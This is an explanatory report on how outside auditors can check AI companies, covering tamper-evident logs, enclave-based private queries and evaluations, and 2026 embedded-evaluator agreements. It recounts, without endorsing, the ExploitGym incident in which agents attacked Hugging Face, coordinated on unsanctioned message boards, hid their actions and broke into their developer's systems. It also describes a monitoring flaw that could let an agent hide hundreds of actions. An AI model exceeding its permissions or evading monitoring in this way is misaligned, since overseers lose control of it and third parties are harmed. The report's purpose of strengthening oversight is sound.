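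Keeping copies of hashes outside the company makes it harder to change old records unnoticed. Each record can include the hash of the one before it, so that the latest hash depends on every earlier record. Once an hour, the gate sends the latest hash and the current count to the auditor and to an independent time-stamp authority. If the company later changes an old record, all the hashes after it change too and no longer match the copies. A million decisions a year is about 114 an hour, so the company can change only the last hundred or so records without detection.

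The company can still lie when it first writes a record, and the auditor needs evidence from someone else to catch that. If the gate's records show 940,000 approvals but the bank made 940,212 payments, at least 212 payments had no recorded approval, even if every signature is valid.

An auditor can test whether a chat service's records are complete by sending messages from ordinary-looking accounts and later asking the company for the records of them. She needs this test because there are no outside records, like a bank's in a financial audit, to compare the company's with. If the company leaves out 1% of its records at random, 300 test messages give her about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The test fails if the company can recognise her accounts, so she should pay for them and use them as a normal customer would.

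### Queries on private data

Some questions concern data that the auditor should not read, such as customers' conversations. She can send a question to the data's owner, who approves it, runs it on the data and returns only the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, from the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, describes a 2023 trial of this method with the Christchurch Call, a coalition formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Outside researchers studied the effects of recommendation algorithms using records of which videos people had been shown, without seeing the raw records. OpenMined also worked with EleutherAI, an AI research group, on a project that let outsiders query a language model's unpublished training data.

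A correct calculation can still give a misleading answer if the data is incomplete. For example, a developer could delete embarrassing conversations before running the query. The auditor can check for missing conversations by asking for totals that should agree, such as the number of conversations in the data and the number the developer billed for.

A recent proposal, called an auditor in a box, gives the job of reading the data to an AI model. An open-weight language model runs inside a trusted execution environment, and the two parties use it as follows:

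1. They agree on a plan that sets out the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the output. Both sign it.
2. Each party checks the attestation, then encrypts its data so that only the box can read it.
3. The box runs the plan and releases the agreed output.

In one demonstration, an AI company may ask only how many chats in a batch of a user's chats concern work and how many are personal. The box returns the totals and none of the text. A plan can restrict the output further, to a single yes or no. One run then can't leak more than one bit of information, whatever else goes wrong, although a thousand runs could leak a thousand bits.

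The designers suggest that an auditor could first work inside an AI company to find out which questions are worth asking, such as whether it trains models on their own written reasoning. She would then leave behind a plan for answering those questions every week. This would not rule out the company doing the same training somewhere the box doesn't monitor, so the designers want her to return regularly to confirm that the box is still connected to the real system and to look for new questions.

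They name other limits. The hardware may be vulnerable to attack, and the model may misinterpret what it reads because it lacks background information, such as how the company allocates its computers. The model will also raise false alarms, so the flagged party needs a way to appeal by giving the box more context.

As with a published classifier, the company under audit can also practise on its own copy of the model to find wording that misleads the model. The box could choose at random among several models, or each side could add a private filter, but a company with enough time might still learn to mislead all the models. The prototype is far from ready to handle real secrets. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and nobody with a reason to cheat has tested it.

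### Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

An auditor who tests a closed model wants to keep her questions secret, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a test secret. They also cite evidence that test data leaked into roughly half of 31 language models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook evaluators' need for secrecy, and that without secrecy neither the evaluators' results nor their independence can be fully trusted.

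In 2024 OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried out a way to test a model while protecting both the model and the test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Anthropic put a model on its own server and the institute put biology questions on another. Each also supplied a mock version in the same format. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, then submitted it with rules on how the real model and questions could be used and who would get the result.

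Staff on both sides read the code and signed their approval. The servers then sent the encrypted model and questions to a trusted execution environment in Microsoft's cloud. That environment ran the test, gave the result to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

The arrangement was meant to hide the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, but the test used a public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset, CAMEL-bio. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) acknowledges this. OpenMined's earlier summary says the weights stayed private to Anthropic and does not mention that they were a stand-in. The summary concludes that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. The test is weak support for that conclusion because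 it involved nothing confidential.

In the pilot, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the test and returning the result. Participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also left two problems for later: the researcher could see the model's full architecture, and a larger group of machines might leak information through the timing of its messages.

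Google repeated the exercise in 2026 with model weights and test prompts that were actually secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that no model had processed before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

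In principle, each side can also black out parts of the code it submits, and software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google found it too difficult to rewrite its model's code to fit this scheme for the pilot, so no outsider could inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build process needs private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

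Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the hardware. The pilot protected the evaluators' prompts well against accidental inclusion in training data, but much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. That may be enough for a test of this kind, since Google would gain only a few prompts and could face a scandal. Evaluators with more sensitive questions, such as a government testing for weapons knowledge, would have reason to insist on a cloud that Google doesn't run and an independent check of the attestation.

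Even a perfect test in a sealed environment covers only the model inside it. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which also includes an interface, safety filters and other parts. It notes that systems built on the same model can have very different risks. A developer could also submit a well-behaved version for the test and serve another to customers. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the tested model's hash with an attestation from the production servers, which the pilot did not set out to do.

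### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

An auditor working on site can find things she didn't know existed and ask about them. But the company can still decide a lot, as it did in the investigation of the ExploitGym episode, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI set the period that the investigators examined. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July 2026, while METR gives the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini seems to be describing the dates the investigators concentrated on, since virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

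The investigation's start and end dates mattered more. Investigators did not cover the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had used during training since May, or the agents' continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to its package store that day, but the investigators were not asked to check that claim.

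On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, or how well OpenAI had investigated its own failure.

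The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

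OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 more, including some duplicates, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is the same kind of check as comparing the gate's approvals with the bank's payments, except that OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

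METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. METR estimated that this access was worth roughly $400,000. Although the volume of text made the models a practical necessity, using them left METR dependent on OpenAI for the analysis tool as well as the evidence.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, METR could say publicly whether the removals mattered. It said that none was important to its conclusions, apart from those it pointed out.

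METR also admits that, while editing the report, its staff were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but an auditor who needs an invitation for the next audit is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. With this access, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds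 of its actions from monitoring.

An outsider with only the public code could hardly have found that. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary.

### Laws on outside evaluation

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from its code on marking AI content, as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, those that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. Evaluators should get enough access to run the test, but the code doesn't entitle them to signing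 keys or to every production setting.

The 2025 texts of two California bills deal more with who may audit than with what auditors may see. SB 813 provides for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, and gives certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, which can keep out those with obvious conflicts of interest. Neither text gives auditors a general right to see a developer's keys, production configuration or unpublished tests, so even a well-qualified auditor may still be shown very little.

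### The 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Leading AI companies later signed an accord at the White House that commits them to using independent auditors. The accord is voluntary (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

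Anthropic chose Faculty, a company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and by that standard Faculty is a poor choice. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

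In October Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that six researchers cannot audit a leading AI company. He says they will spend much of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and he compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Six people can still investigate a few questions properly if they choose the questions themselves and say which ones they had no time for.

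OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a broader review of monitoring depends on further agreement |
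| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, they can speak only with certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The last gap is the most serious. An evaluator can find that a training run went well without learning whether the company would have stopped it if it had gone badly.

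The agreements give auditors access to some material that companies usually withhold. Transluce will see OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research will see monitoring systems and relevant training data. The published terms do not mention signing keys, but auditors don't need them. It is more useful for them to see the production configuration, who can use each key, and a complete log of what each key has signed.

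### Developers' reasons for limits, and the replies

OpenMined lists user privacy, security and intellectual property as companies' main reasons for refusing access. Privacy is a good reason to keep an auditor from browsing customers' conversations, but a weak reason to withhold the number of messages a filter blocked, since the query methods can supply that number without showing her any text.

Security is a good reason to make auditors work on the company's premises and devices, as they did in the monitoring review. But it can't justify permanently withholding a weakness from the public once the company has fixed it.

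Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The bar seems reasonable if it ends soon after the audit. Having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking freely, so some interviews should be held without a company observer.

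The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the details of how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people and also help a competitor copy it. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over whole reports and only removes confidential information.

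OpenAI also said that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, but METR and Redwood Research could not do so independently in the monitoring review. Apollo Research has better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.
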